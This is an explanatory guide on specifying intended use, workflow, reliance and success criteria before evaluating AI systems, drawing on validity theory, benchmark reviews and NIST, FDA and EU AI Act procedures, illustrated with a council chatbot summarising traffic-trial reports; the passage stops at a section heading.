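# Specifying the Task Before Measuring AI Performance: Intended Use, Reliance and Success Criteria

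## What a task specification is and why a score depends on it

A task specification is a statement of the job an AI system is to do, which an evaluator writes before measuring how well the system does it. It covers what the system is for, the work that goes on around it, who will rely on its output and what counts as a good enough result. Evaluators need one because a system's score changes with all four, sometimes by enough to turn a pass into a fail.

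Suppose a city's transport department tries out new traffic-light software at eight junctions for three months, and average waiting times fall by 12%. The engineers warn in their report that the trial ran through the school holidays, that two of the junctions got slower, and that without comparison junctions they cannot tell whether the software caused the fall. A council officer pastes the report into a chatbot and types "summarise this". The chatbot replies with one sentence, "A three-month trial shows that the new traffic-light software cuts waiting times by 12%." This is a decent answer to that request because it is short, keeps to the subject and gets the main number right.

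Now suppose the officer types "summarise this without overstating what the evidence supports" and gets the same sentence. It fails this time, because "cuts" asserts a cause that the engineers declined to assert, the present tense generalises from eight junctions to all junctions, and the sentence omits the holidays. (Researchers have found this sort of error in AI summaries of real scientific papers.) Since the verdict changes with the request, nobody could settle whether the sentence is good by studying only the sentence and the report. Perhaps any summary worth having avoids overstatement, whether or not the officer asks. If so, the first request had an unwritten criterion, and a grader who scored summaries only for coverage and brevity would have passed this one despite the overstatement.

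### The terms and the four parts

People in the field use several terms loosely, so this section defines them. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data sources and interface, as people use it. The officer's chatbot is a system, so if its operator rewrites the standing instructions, the summaries will change even though the model has not. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or systems. The construct is the quality they want to measure. Constructs tend to be abstract ("reasoning", "faithfulness to a source"), so researchers measure a proxy, which is something easier to observe that stands in for the construct. Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use.

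GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, illustrates all these parts clearly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the proxy is a set of short word problems, and the scoring rule gives a point when the model's answer exactly matches the right one. The researchers judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but are more doubtful when readers take the same scores as a measure of "logical reasoning".

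A task specification has four parts.

1. Intended use: the purpose the system serves, its users and the conditions they work in. The council officer may want to know whether the traffic report is worth an hour's reading, or may want a sentence to put in front of councillors.
2. Workflow: the sequence of steps, by people and machines, in which someone produces, checks and uses the output. A colleague might compare the sentence with the report before it goes out, or it might go straight on to the council's website.
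3. Reliance: acting on the output, wholly or partly, in place of one's own work or judgment. An officer who will read the report anyway relies on the summary very little. Councillors who see only the sentence rely on it completely.
4. Success criteria: the properties that the output or its outcome must have, each with a way to observe it and a level that is good enough. "No claim stronger than the source's" is only a property. It becomes a criterion once somebody says who will compare the claims with the source, and how many failures in a hundred summaries are tolerable.

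As written, the officer's two requests differ only in the fourth part. The reason for the stricter wording is usually in the third part, because overstatement causes harm when readers never see the source.

### A summary and its purpose

This idea was present in research on automatic summarising well before chatbots. Karen Spärck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, a will-o'-the-wisp. Sources, readers and purposes for reading all differ, and she saw no reason why any one summary should suit them all even moderately well. She concluded: "It is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for."

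Spärck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, sorted the factors that make up a summary's context into three classes. Input factors describe the source material, including its structure, length, language and genre, how much specialist knowledge it assumes, and whether it comes from one source or several.

Purpose factors, which she thought the most important, are situation, audience and use. Situation is how much the summariser knows in advance about who will use the summary, for what and when. She called a situation "tied" when the summariser knows this, as with product summaries that a marketing department wants for one sales drive, and "floating" otherwise. Audience is the class of reader, with its knowledge and language skills. Use is what the summary is for: finding the source, previewing it, replacing it, refreshing the memory of it or prompting someone to read it.

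Output factors describe whether the summary covers all the important content or only some kinds, whether it is continuous text or divided under headings, and what style it uses. An informative summary reports what the source says on a topic, while an indicative one only notes that the topic comes up. A summary can also be critical, or can compare several sources.

Given the input, the summariser tries to choose an output that satisfies the purpose. The analysis narrows the options and leaves the summariser to judge among those that remain. Spärck Jones did not think it would dictate a single right summary, because people write summaries for future readers whom nobody can fully foresee.

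On this scheme, "summarise this" specifies an input but no purpose. A summary written without a stated purpose still makes assumptions about its readers. Spärck Jones pointed out that a summary which simply mirrors its source presumes readers who know about as much as the source's own readers did. A traffic engineer who sees "12% over three months" may well ask which three months, but a councillor probably won't.

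Her worked example was a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. The librarians vary a good deal and may not have the original review to hand, so the summary has to replace it. She concluded that the summary should cover the whole review, in running text attached to the book's bibliographic details, and indicate which aspects of the book the reviewer considered and with what attitude. She then described tests at different depths. The easiest is to check that the administrative details are all there. A harder test is whether librarians can reach a decision from the summary, although if they can't, a vague review may be to blame. The test closest to real quality is whether they make the same decisions from the summary as they would from the full review. This test is expensive because it needs independent decisions and careful sampling,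 and possibly a large study, since other things such as the book's price also affect purchases.

Checking the administrative details is an intrinsic evaluation, which assesses the output itself, while comparing the librarians' decisions is an extrinsic evaluation, which assesses the output's effect on a job. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, explain extrinsic evaluation using the example of a search engine that includes a program for analysing the grammar of sentences. The evaluator runs the search engine with and without the analyser, or replaces it with a competing one, and compares the answers users get, judging the analyser only by what it adds to the search engine.

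A difference in a system's score may not matter for the task it is used for. In *Automatic language and information processing*, Spärck Jones (2001) advised evaluators, "Don't look at the system, look at its role", and gave examples from speech recognition, where the usual measure was the word error rate, a count of wrongly inserted, dropped and substituted words. Someone skimming transcripts for anything of interest may hardly notice a small difference in that rate. A search engine for recordings normally leaves words like "the" and "of" out of its index, so errors in those words don't affect its results. In a spoken flight-inquiry service, a system that misrecognizes part of the first question but asks a sensible follow-up can end with the same information, after the same number of turns, as one that recognized every word.

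She saw value in laboratory tests. She credited the American government's programmes of controlled evaluation with greatly improving speech recognition, and she allowed that comparing a summary with its source, or with a summary written by a human, is a useful rough check during development. But she objected to drawing conclusions about use from tests that left out the users.

Researchers were slow to act on this. In a later review (2007), also called *Automatic summarising*, Spärck Jones found that evaluation still had to do much more to address the purposes and contexts of summaries. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) reports that purpose factors, which she had ranked first, were still getting little attention.

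### From a score to a decision

Specialists in educational testing reached much the same view through having to defend decisions about pupils and job applicants, often against people whom the decisions had hurt. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, gives the definition from the joint standards of three American professional bodies, which describe validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for proposed uses. A claim that a test is valid is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the scores will be interpreted and used.

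The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), held that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores and any action based on that meaning, not of the test itself. Scores depend on who is answering and in what setting, as well as on the test items. He named two main ways an interpretation can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and omits part of what it should measure. For example, a grader who is supposed to measure overstatement in summaries might check only for wrong numbers. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to the construct affects the scores. Difficult prose in a science test lowers the marks of weak readers, and a famous passage in a reading test raises the marks of pupils who already know it. Similarly, an AI model can lose points for failing to produce a strict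 data format, which 21.1% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues require, or gain points because the test questions were in its training data.

Messick adds the qualification that difficult prose belongs in the test if the job itself demands reading skill as well as subject knowledge. Similarly, whether formatting errors are noise depends on the intended use. They are noise to a researcher who wants to know whether a model can reason, but they are part of the result for an engineer whose software has to read the model's output.

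Michael Kane, then at the testing organisation ACT, turned the principle into a procedure. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the literature explained in detail how to collect each kind of validity evidence but gave hardly any help with deciding which kind to collect. Without that help, testers pick whatever evidence is easiest to get. Kane proposed that they first write down the interpretive argument, which consists of every inference and assumption leading from the score to the conclusion or action. They then build a validity argument to evaluate the interpretive argument, concentrating on its weakest steps.

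Kane developed the approach further, most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, sets out four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. Suppose the transport department tests its chatbot on 200 past reports, and graders find 180 of the summaries (90%) free of overstatement. The department proposes to publish the chatbot's summaries on its website with no human check. The four inferences connect the 90% score to that decision as follows.

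Scoring is the step from what the graders saw to the number, and it assumes that they applied the right rule in the same way each time. If half of them would have let "cuts waiting times by 12%" through instead of failing it, the 90% depends partly on who did the grading.

Generalisation is the inference from the score on these 200 reports to the score on all the reports that the department might have put in the test. If somebody drew the 200 at random from a large archive, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 93% through chance alone. That range doesn't apply if somebody chose 200 tidy reports because they were easy to get.

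Applying a test score to real work requires extrapolation, because the conditions may differ. The testers may have written careful instructions, while busy officers will type "summarise this". They may have used clean text files, while real reports arrive as scans with half the findings in tables. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) illustrates how much a small change can matter. Asking someone to name the capital of Laos from memory gives different evidence about their knowledge of geography than asking them to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Batalis, a biochemist who writes about AI safety evaluations, similarly argues that a model's ability to spot errors testers have planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has just failed.

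The last inference, implications, goes from expected performance to the decision. If the 90% holds up in daily use and the department publishes 50 summaries a month, about five will overstate their evidence, and the public won't know which five. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm those summaries do and on what the department would publish otherwise, so more testing of the chatbot won't settle it. If an officer compares each summary with its report before publication, the same 90% might be enough, provided the officer catches the errors.

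The four parts of a task specification provide the information for these inferences. The success criteria determine what the graders score. The intended use and the workflow describe the conditions the tester is extrapolating to, and reliance determines how much harm an uncaught error can do. A tester without a specification can still complete scoring and generalisation, which may be why so many evaluations stop there.

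Not everyone in testing accepts the whole scheme. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it, and that mixing them has held back both theory and practice. For an evaluator the dispute is mostly about labels, since both questions need an answer either way. But it is useful to keep them separate, because the department could have excellent evidence that 90% of its summaries are faithful and still have no case for publishing them unchecked.

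### How often evaluators skip the step

Bean and colleagues counted how benchmark makers handle these questions. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 or 2020 (depending on the conference) to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a small language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, answering a fixed list of questions about each.

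| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| A complete real-world task | under 10% |
| Scoring at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| A human baseline for comparison | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Any evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

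About a fifth of the benchmarks came with no definition of what they measure, and 46.6% came with no justification of validity. Other researchers would dispute roughly half of the definitions given, such as those of "harmlessness". (Raw counts in the appendix put the contested definitions slightly ahead, 225 to 203.) A contested definition is not a fault in itself, and stating one at least lets readers disagree with it. A missing justification is harder to excuse, because an article only had to argue something like that its design captured users' intentions better.

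The appendix gives the figures most relevant to extrapolation. Only 23 articles compared their benchmark's results with results from a more realistic setting. The reviewers classed another 119 benchmarks as already realistic and found no comparison for 308.

These numbers deserve some caution. One main reviewer coded each article, and when a second coded a sample of 46, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate, so a difference of a few points means little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and everything since 2024. Its questions covered definitions, tasks, scoring and evidence, but not who would rely on the output or what they would do with it, so a benchmark could do well on every row of the table and still omit most of a task specification.

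*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of "general" ability to the museum in the children's book that gave the paper its title. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but when Grover, the Sesame Street character, opens a door labelled "Everything Else", he finds himself outside. The paper argues that the benchmarks rest on the same mistake, because any dataset is finite, specific and selected by somebody.

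Their two main cases are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. GLUE was meant to measure general language understanding. Its creators began with about 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. The remaining tasks were a reasonable collection, but nobody had derived them from an account of what understanding language involves. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had passed the human score on GLUE's successor, and called this an important milestone toward general AI.

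The position paper by Raji and colleagues offers argument and examples, whereas the later review offers counts. They don't deny that such benchmarks are useful, and there is a fair case for using general scores to screen models initially. But they reject the most natural fix, adding more tasks. They want benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context, and they borrow an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff to explain why context matters even when scores look alike. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for a program that sorts irises by species, but even 99% might be too low for one that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous when the user intends to eat them.

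## Stating the decision the evaluation must inform

An evaluation is only worth running if its result could change what somebody does. A task specification therefore starts with a decision statement, which records who will use the result, what they will decide from it, and which result would change their mind. The decision is the last step in Kane's chain of inferences, but an evaluator should write it down first because it determines how strong the evidence has to be at every earlier step.

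An evaluation plan should state which result would change the decision. Suppose the transport department has already signed a three-year contract for its chatbot. No score will now affect the purchase, but a score might still affect whether an officer checks each summary before it goes on the website, so the plan should name that decision. If the department would publish unchecked summaries whether 95% or 60% of them were faithful, it can save money by not running the test.

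### Four decisions about one chatbot

The department might test its chatbot for any of four reasons, and each calls for a different test.

| Decision | Test items | Prompting effort | Number to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two models should run the chatbot | The same reports for both, hard enough to separate them | Equal for both | The difference, with its uncertainty |
| Whether to publish its summaries | A random sample of the reports it will meet, bad scans included | Whatever officers really type | The failure rate in ordinary use, and in the worst group of reports |
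| Which faults to fix | Reports picked to provoke suspected errors | Ordinary settings, then one change at a time | A count of each kind of error, with examples |
| What is the most the model can do | The hardest reports available | As much as the budget allows | The best score, with the effort and attempts it took |

To choose between two models, the department needs reports that one model summarises well and the other doesn't, since a report that both summarise well gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose model A passes on 180 of 200 reports and model B on 170. If they differ on 30 reports, with A passing on 20 and B on 10, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. If they differ on only 10 and A passes on all of them, the chance is about one in 500. The totals are the same in both cases, so the department should also count the reports on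 which the models differ.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators comparing models always to use the same grading criteria and graders, but to decide how far to standardise prompts based on the evaluation's purpose. An identical prompt is fair if officers will type the same words whichever model the department picks. If engineers will rewrite the instructions to suit the chosen model, each model should get the same number of hours of rewriting, because a prompt that suits A may make B look worse than it would perform in use.

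Approval depends on how the chatbot will behave when the department uses it, including with careless prompts. For this, the Network suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The two can lead to different decisions. A score of 180 out of 200 might combine 152 passes on 160 clean text files (95%) with 28 passes on 40 scans (70%). The department could then approve the chatbot for clean files only.

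Approval also depends on how reliably the system performs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports tests of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The tests covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability (a combination of consistency, robustness and the ability to predict one's own failures) improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the newest model tested is now about a year old. Still, the department shouldn't assume that a higher-scoring replacement will also be more reliable.

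Someone looking for faults needs to know which failures recur. The overall pass rate is nearly useless to them, because the testers chose the items to cause failures. The Princeton University researchers explain that two agents can have equal accuracy while one always fails on the same tasks, which engineers can work on, and the other fails on different tasks each time. The researchers also examined the full record of each run on a customer-service benchmark and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final accuracy scores could not have shown.

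People usually want to know the most a model can do because they worry about misuse or want to know whether a task is worth attempting. The evaluator then tries many prompts and settings and risks tuning them to the test. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends using a handful of items for first experiments, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score, with no overlap. These shares are a rule of thumb, and scoring fewer items makes the result less precise. If the department holds back 50 of its 200 reports and the chatbot passes on 45 of them, the true rate could be from about 79% to 96%, compared with 85% to 93% when all 200 counted.

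The number of attempts matters just as much. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent with a 70% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, but will succeed on all five only 17% of the time. An evaluator worried about a criminal who can keep trying needs the 99.8% figure. An officer who will use the first answer needs the 70%, and an engineer whose process breaks if any of five attempts fails needs the 17%.

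### Three official procedures

In 2026, government bodies published three procedures that begin with the purpose of the evaluation. The earliest, the draft NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST announced the draft on 30 January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and intends it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI systems. Its voluntary practices fall into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

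The group on objectives has two practices. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes Practice 1.1 as writing down the construct and the intended use of the measurements, which is easily confused with the intended use of the system. The chatbot is meant to summarise reports for the public, whereas the measurements are meant to help someone decide whether it may do so unchecked. NIST also notes under this practice that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case. Practice 1.2 is to choose benchmarks and record whether each one measures the construct directly or through a proxy.

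An evaluator may find at this point that a benchmark is the wrong tool. Smith reports that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks work best on structured, stable tasks with checkable answers and less well on tasks that are subjective or involve people. The department could use a benchmark to check that "12%" appears correctly in a summary, but it would need a study with councillors to find out whether they come away with a false belief about the traffic lights.

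The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether language models show racial bias when they recommend houses to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, concludes that the highest-stakes choices are what to measure and why. For example, a system might recommend affordable, suitable houses to every buyer and still send Black and white buyers with the same budget to different neighbourhoods. A test of how well the houses suit each buyer would not show this. NFHA wants NIST to make testing for discrimination an explicit part of evaluation objectives in fields such as housing and lending, and to involve legal and compliance staff in writing those objectives. The letter gives no figures from NFHA's test, so it is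 better evidence of where an evaluation can go wrong than of how often this happens.

The Network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It published areas of consensus in February, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its July guide draws on AI 800-2 and sets out three steps, in order, for third-party evaluators who use existing tests.

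1. Purpose. The evaluators determine why they are doing the evaluation, for example to compare models or to assess the risk that someone will misuse one for hacking.
2. Construct. They define what they are measuring precisely enough to observe it, state what they are leaving out, and measure any sub-components separately. For the department, an unsupported causal claim and a missing caveat would be separate components of overstatement.
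3. Validity. They justify the choice of tasks and metrics, compare the test with existing ones, discuss its limitations, and consider whether it should predict a real-world outcome or measure an abstract concept.

The guide illustrates the effect of purpose with software that screens job applicants. Recall is the share of strong candidates that the software shortlists, and precision is the share of the shortlist that is strong. If 20 of 100 applicants are strong, one program might shortlist 40 people, including 19 of the strong ones, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 48%. Another might shortlist 12, of whom 11 are strong, for a recall of 55% and a precision of 92%. Which program is better depends on the firm's needs. A firm most concerned about missing a good engineer should prefer the longer list, while a firm with time for only a dozen interviews should prefer the shorter one.

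The Network leaves the interpretation of results outside the guide's scope, so an evaluator could complete all three steps without asking which score would change the decision. The glossary offers a partial remedy in its entry on preregistration, which describes evaluators drafting and approving the report of results before they start work with the model. Trying to write the report's recommendation before there are any results will soon show evaluators whether they know how they will use them.

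It also matters who writes down the purpose. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on AI testing, distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the needs of a particular use. A vendor can verify its chatbot alone, but validation requires knowledge of the use, its context and the organisation's requirements, which the department has and the vendor mostly lacks. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, goes further and has evaluators collect the concerns of the people affected in a "context brief", from which they derive the framework's constructs.

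NIST's other draft of 2026, AI 200-2, covers all kinds of AI systems and is not limited to benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement of 7 August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and a TEVV-Athlon is an assessment made up of several "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts of interest. The draft illustrates the method with a constructed example. For the transport department, the four stages might go like this.

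1. Articulate and organise. The department writes down that it wants to know whether it can publish summaries unchecked, and organises the assessment around that.
2. Define and construct. It picks overstatement as the concept to measure and designs two exercises. Graders will compare summaries with the reports, and councillors will read only the summaries and then say what they think each trial showed.
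3. Apply and measure. It runs both exercises and records the results.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It works out what the results support. If the graders pass 90% of the summaries but a third of the councillors still believe that a trial proved more than it did, the graders' criteria were probably too lenient.

In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Larry Marks (2026), a risk and compliance adviser, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Before relying on a result, he would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected them and what it didn't test. But without a standard list, an organisation can also choose an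 objective that it already knows its system will meet. A dated decision statement, written before anyone has seen a score, at least makes that easier to spot.

NIST released both documents as initial public drafts. Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and the Network's July guide still links to the draft. Comments on AI 200-2 closed on 6 October. Anyone citing either document in a contract should first check for a later version.

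### How regulators tie evidence to use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than NIST in linking the amount of evidence to the decision. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company first states the question of interest, which the model will help to answer. It then describes the context of use, which covers the model's role and scope in answering that question and what other evidence will count. Next it assesses the model risk. Only then can it plan how to show that the model's output is credible, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

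Model risk combines model influence with decision consequence. Influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence in the decision, and consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The FDA expects the evidence supporting the model to be in proportion to the model risk.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict who is at low risk, so that those people can go home. The question of interest is which participants don't need monitoring in hospital. Because the model's prediction alone determines who goes home, its influence is high. The consequence is also high, since someone who has the reaction at home may not get treatment in time.

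Suppose the company gives the same model less influence, so that a participant goes home only if a doctor and a blood test also indicate low risk. A wrong decision is just as dangerous as before, but the model can no longer cause one by itself, so the company can justify a less rigorous evaluation of the model.

The FDA doesn't prescribe figures, but some invented ones show how much more evidence the company may need if the model decides alone. Suppose the company requires the model to catch at least 80% of the people who will have the reaction when it only advises, and at least 95% when it decides alone. To show 80% with 95% confidence, the company needs 14 past cases of the reaction, and the model must catch them all. To show 95% with the same confidence, it needs 59 cases, again with no misses. If the reaction is rare, the earlier trials may not have produced 59 cases, and then the company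 can't justify letting the model decide alone, however good it is.

The EU AI Act gives a similar role to a system's intended purpose. This is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider that advertises its software as ready to reject applicants by itself will therefore struggle to argue later that the software was only meant to give advice.

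Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems, including software for filtering job applications, before they go on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A provider of screening software must therefore choose recall, precision or some mixture of the two before it sees the scores. Narrowing the stated purpose only partly limits the provider's obligations, because it must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under Article 25, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can take on the provider's duties.

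Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

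### A decision statement for the report summaries

The transport department's chatbot probably falls outside the high-risk class, so no regulator will require the department to write any of this down. The department could still follow the FDA's approach and state how much will depend on the chatbot's output alone.

| Vague | Usable |
|---|---|
| We will evaluate the quality of the chatbot's summaries to support responsible adoption. | In March the head of communications will decide whether the chatbot's summaries of trial reports may go on the public website without a human check. She will allow it only if the share of summaries that overstate their report, in a random sample of last year's reports and with the prompts officers really use, is below a limit she sets before the test. Otherwise an officer will compare every summary with its report before publication. |

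If the chatbot then scores 90%, publishing the summaries, checking them and scrapping the project would all be consistent with the vague statement. With the usable statement, the head of communications only has to compare the 10% failure rate with her limit.

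## Describing the workflow around the system

To test her chatbot realistically, the head of communications needs to know which prompts officers actually use, which reports they paste in, and what happens to a summary after the chatbot produces it. Mapping the workflow means writing this down, preferably after watching people work and reading the logs as well as asking their manager.

| What to record | An answer for the transport department |
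|---|---|
| Which cases reach the system | Long trial reports. Officers summarise the short ones themselves. |
| What goes in | Pasted text, with the tables scrambled and the charts missing, and usually the words "summarise this" |
| What comes out | One paragraph, without page references |
| Who or what acts next | An officer trims the paragraph to fit the web page, and publishing software posts it overnight |
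| What happens when the system fails | If the chatbot can't read a scan, the officer pastes in the press release instead |
| Which other uses are foreseeable | Councillors' assistants copy the paragraph into briefing notes before votes on funding |

Each of these invented answers would change the test. An officer short of space may cut the caveat about school holidays, so graders should read the published paragraph as well as the chatbot's draft. A summary can be faithful to the press release and still overstate the report. The head of communications was deciding about a public web page, so she may want a stricter limit, or a warning on the page, once she learns that councillors rely on the same paragraph when they vote.

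The best time to map the workflow is before the system is introduced. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) advises evaluators who plan a before-and-after comparison to document business as usual precisely while it is still going on. If nobody recorded how often officers' own summaries overstated a report, the department can't tell whether the system's 10% failure rate is better or worse than the officers' rate.

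Testers can also use the map to decide what to reproduce. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends reaching the system the way its users do, with the same filters, connected tools and memory of earlier sessions. It also warns that a connected tool may return garbled output or be unavailable, and a test set of clean questions would not trigger either problem.

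### Context specification

The answers to these questions are usually scattered among people who each see one part of the job. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a four-stage method for collecting them. This method is the "Contextualize" step of the CIRCLE framework.

1. Inputs. The team gathers organisation charts, vendor documents, policies and logs. It records what the system is for, how people might foreseeably vary that use, and who will decide about it, operate it, oversee it or feel its effects.
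2. Activities. The team first elicits concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and document review. It then groups and filters them and defines each as a construct. Finally it traces how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome people care about, and what somebody could observe along the way.
3. Outputs. The main one is the context brief, a document covering the people involved, the likely uses, the constraints, the decision points and the evidence still needed.
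4. Outcomes. The organisation now has an agreed account of success and harm, and can use it to design a pilot or decide whether to go ahead.

A language model can help with the documents, for instance by summarising policies and suggesting interview topics. But Holmes and colleagues expect the team to learn about informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure only by talking to people, because few organisations write such things down.

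The most useful part of the brief for an evaluator is a mapping from items to constructs to indicators. An item is a concern stated in the words of someone who has it, and an indicator is something observable that bears on the construct. For each construct, the team also notes whether a computer test could be enough to assess it or someone must watch the system in use.

Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that must quickly fill safety-critical controller posts across 20 regions. It is considering buying a tool that ranks applicants before interview, with a chatbot that staff can question about each candidate. The first two columns below paraphrase the published mapping. The indicators are illustrative, and some come from the evidence needs in the sample brief.

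| Item | Construct | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per completed shortlist, corrections included |
| Do employees lean on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | How often screeners override a ranking, and in which direction |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Whether anyone records overrides, and under whose name |
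| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates by region and by group of applicants |

The sample brief also includes "linking mechanisms", which are plausible ways the tool's behaviour could lead to a result. Under time pressure, screeners may trust the top-ranked candidates. A chatbot summary may settle their view of a candidate before they open the application. The ranking may reward skills other than those a controller needs when trains stop running. A test of the ranking model alone would miss the first two, because they depend on what the screeners do.

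The example also shows how easily a use can drift. The operator says the chatbot is for ranking applicants before interviews and supporting screeners, but in the brief staff also consult it during hiring meetings. The sample brief's list of stakeholders includes only screeners, the hiring manager and someone from operations, and omits the applicants, who were in an earlier list. A real team should put the applicants back, since they are the people most likely to notice an unfair rejection.

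The operator is hypothetical, so the example illustrates the method but does not test whether it helps. Nobody has compared decisions made with and without a context brief, and Holmes and colleagues say that trials in real organisations are still to come. They also warn that the method depends on decent internal records and people skilled at drawing out concerns, and many organisations lack one or both.

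### The stream of cases

The mix of cases that reaches a system can change how useful its output is, even if the system stays the same. Suppose the department buys a program to flag summaries that overstate their reports. The program has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the overstated summaries, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it passes 90% of the sound ones.

The vendor tested the program on 1,000 summaries, half of them overstated. It correctly flagged 450 of the 500 overstated summaries and wrongly flagged 50 of the 500 sound ones, so 90% of its flags were correct.

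Now the department runs the program on 1,000 summaries, of which only 1% are overstated. The program flags 9 of the 10 overstated summaries, but also 99 of the 990 sound ones (10%). Only 9 of its 108 alarms, about 8%, are correct. An officer who sees eleven false alarms for every true one may well stop opening them.

If *p* is the share of cases that are positive, the share of alarms that are right is

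sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

At the chatbot's failure rate of 10%, this comes to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The program's passes become more trustworthy as errors get rarer. In the vendor's test, 50 of the 500 summaries the program passed were overstated. If only 1% of all summaries were overstated, that would fall to 1 of 892. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as the share of overstated summaries changes, and they may not. If the vendor's overstatements were blatant and the department's are subtle, the real figures will be worse.

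In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), staff at a screening service in Aberdeen took another look at scans that an AI tool had flagged but the usual human readers had cleared. Few cancers remain among scans that readers have already cleared. The tool flagged 1,345 scans, staff recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer, which is less than 1% of the flags. The extra looks could still be worthwhile, since 63% took half a minute or less and routine reading had missed all 11 cancers.

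### One tool, several places

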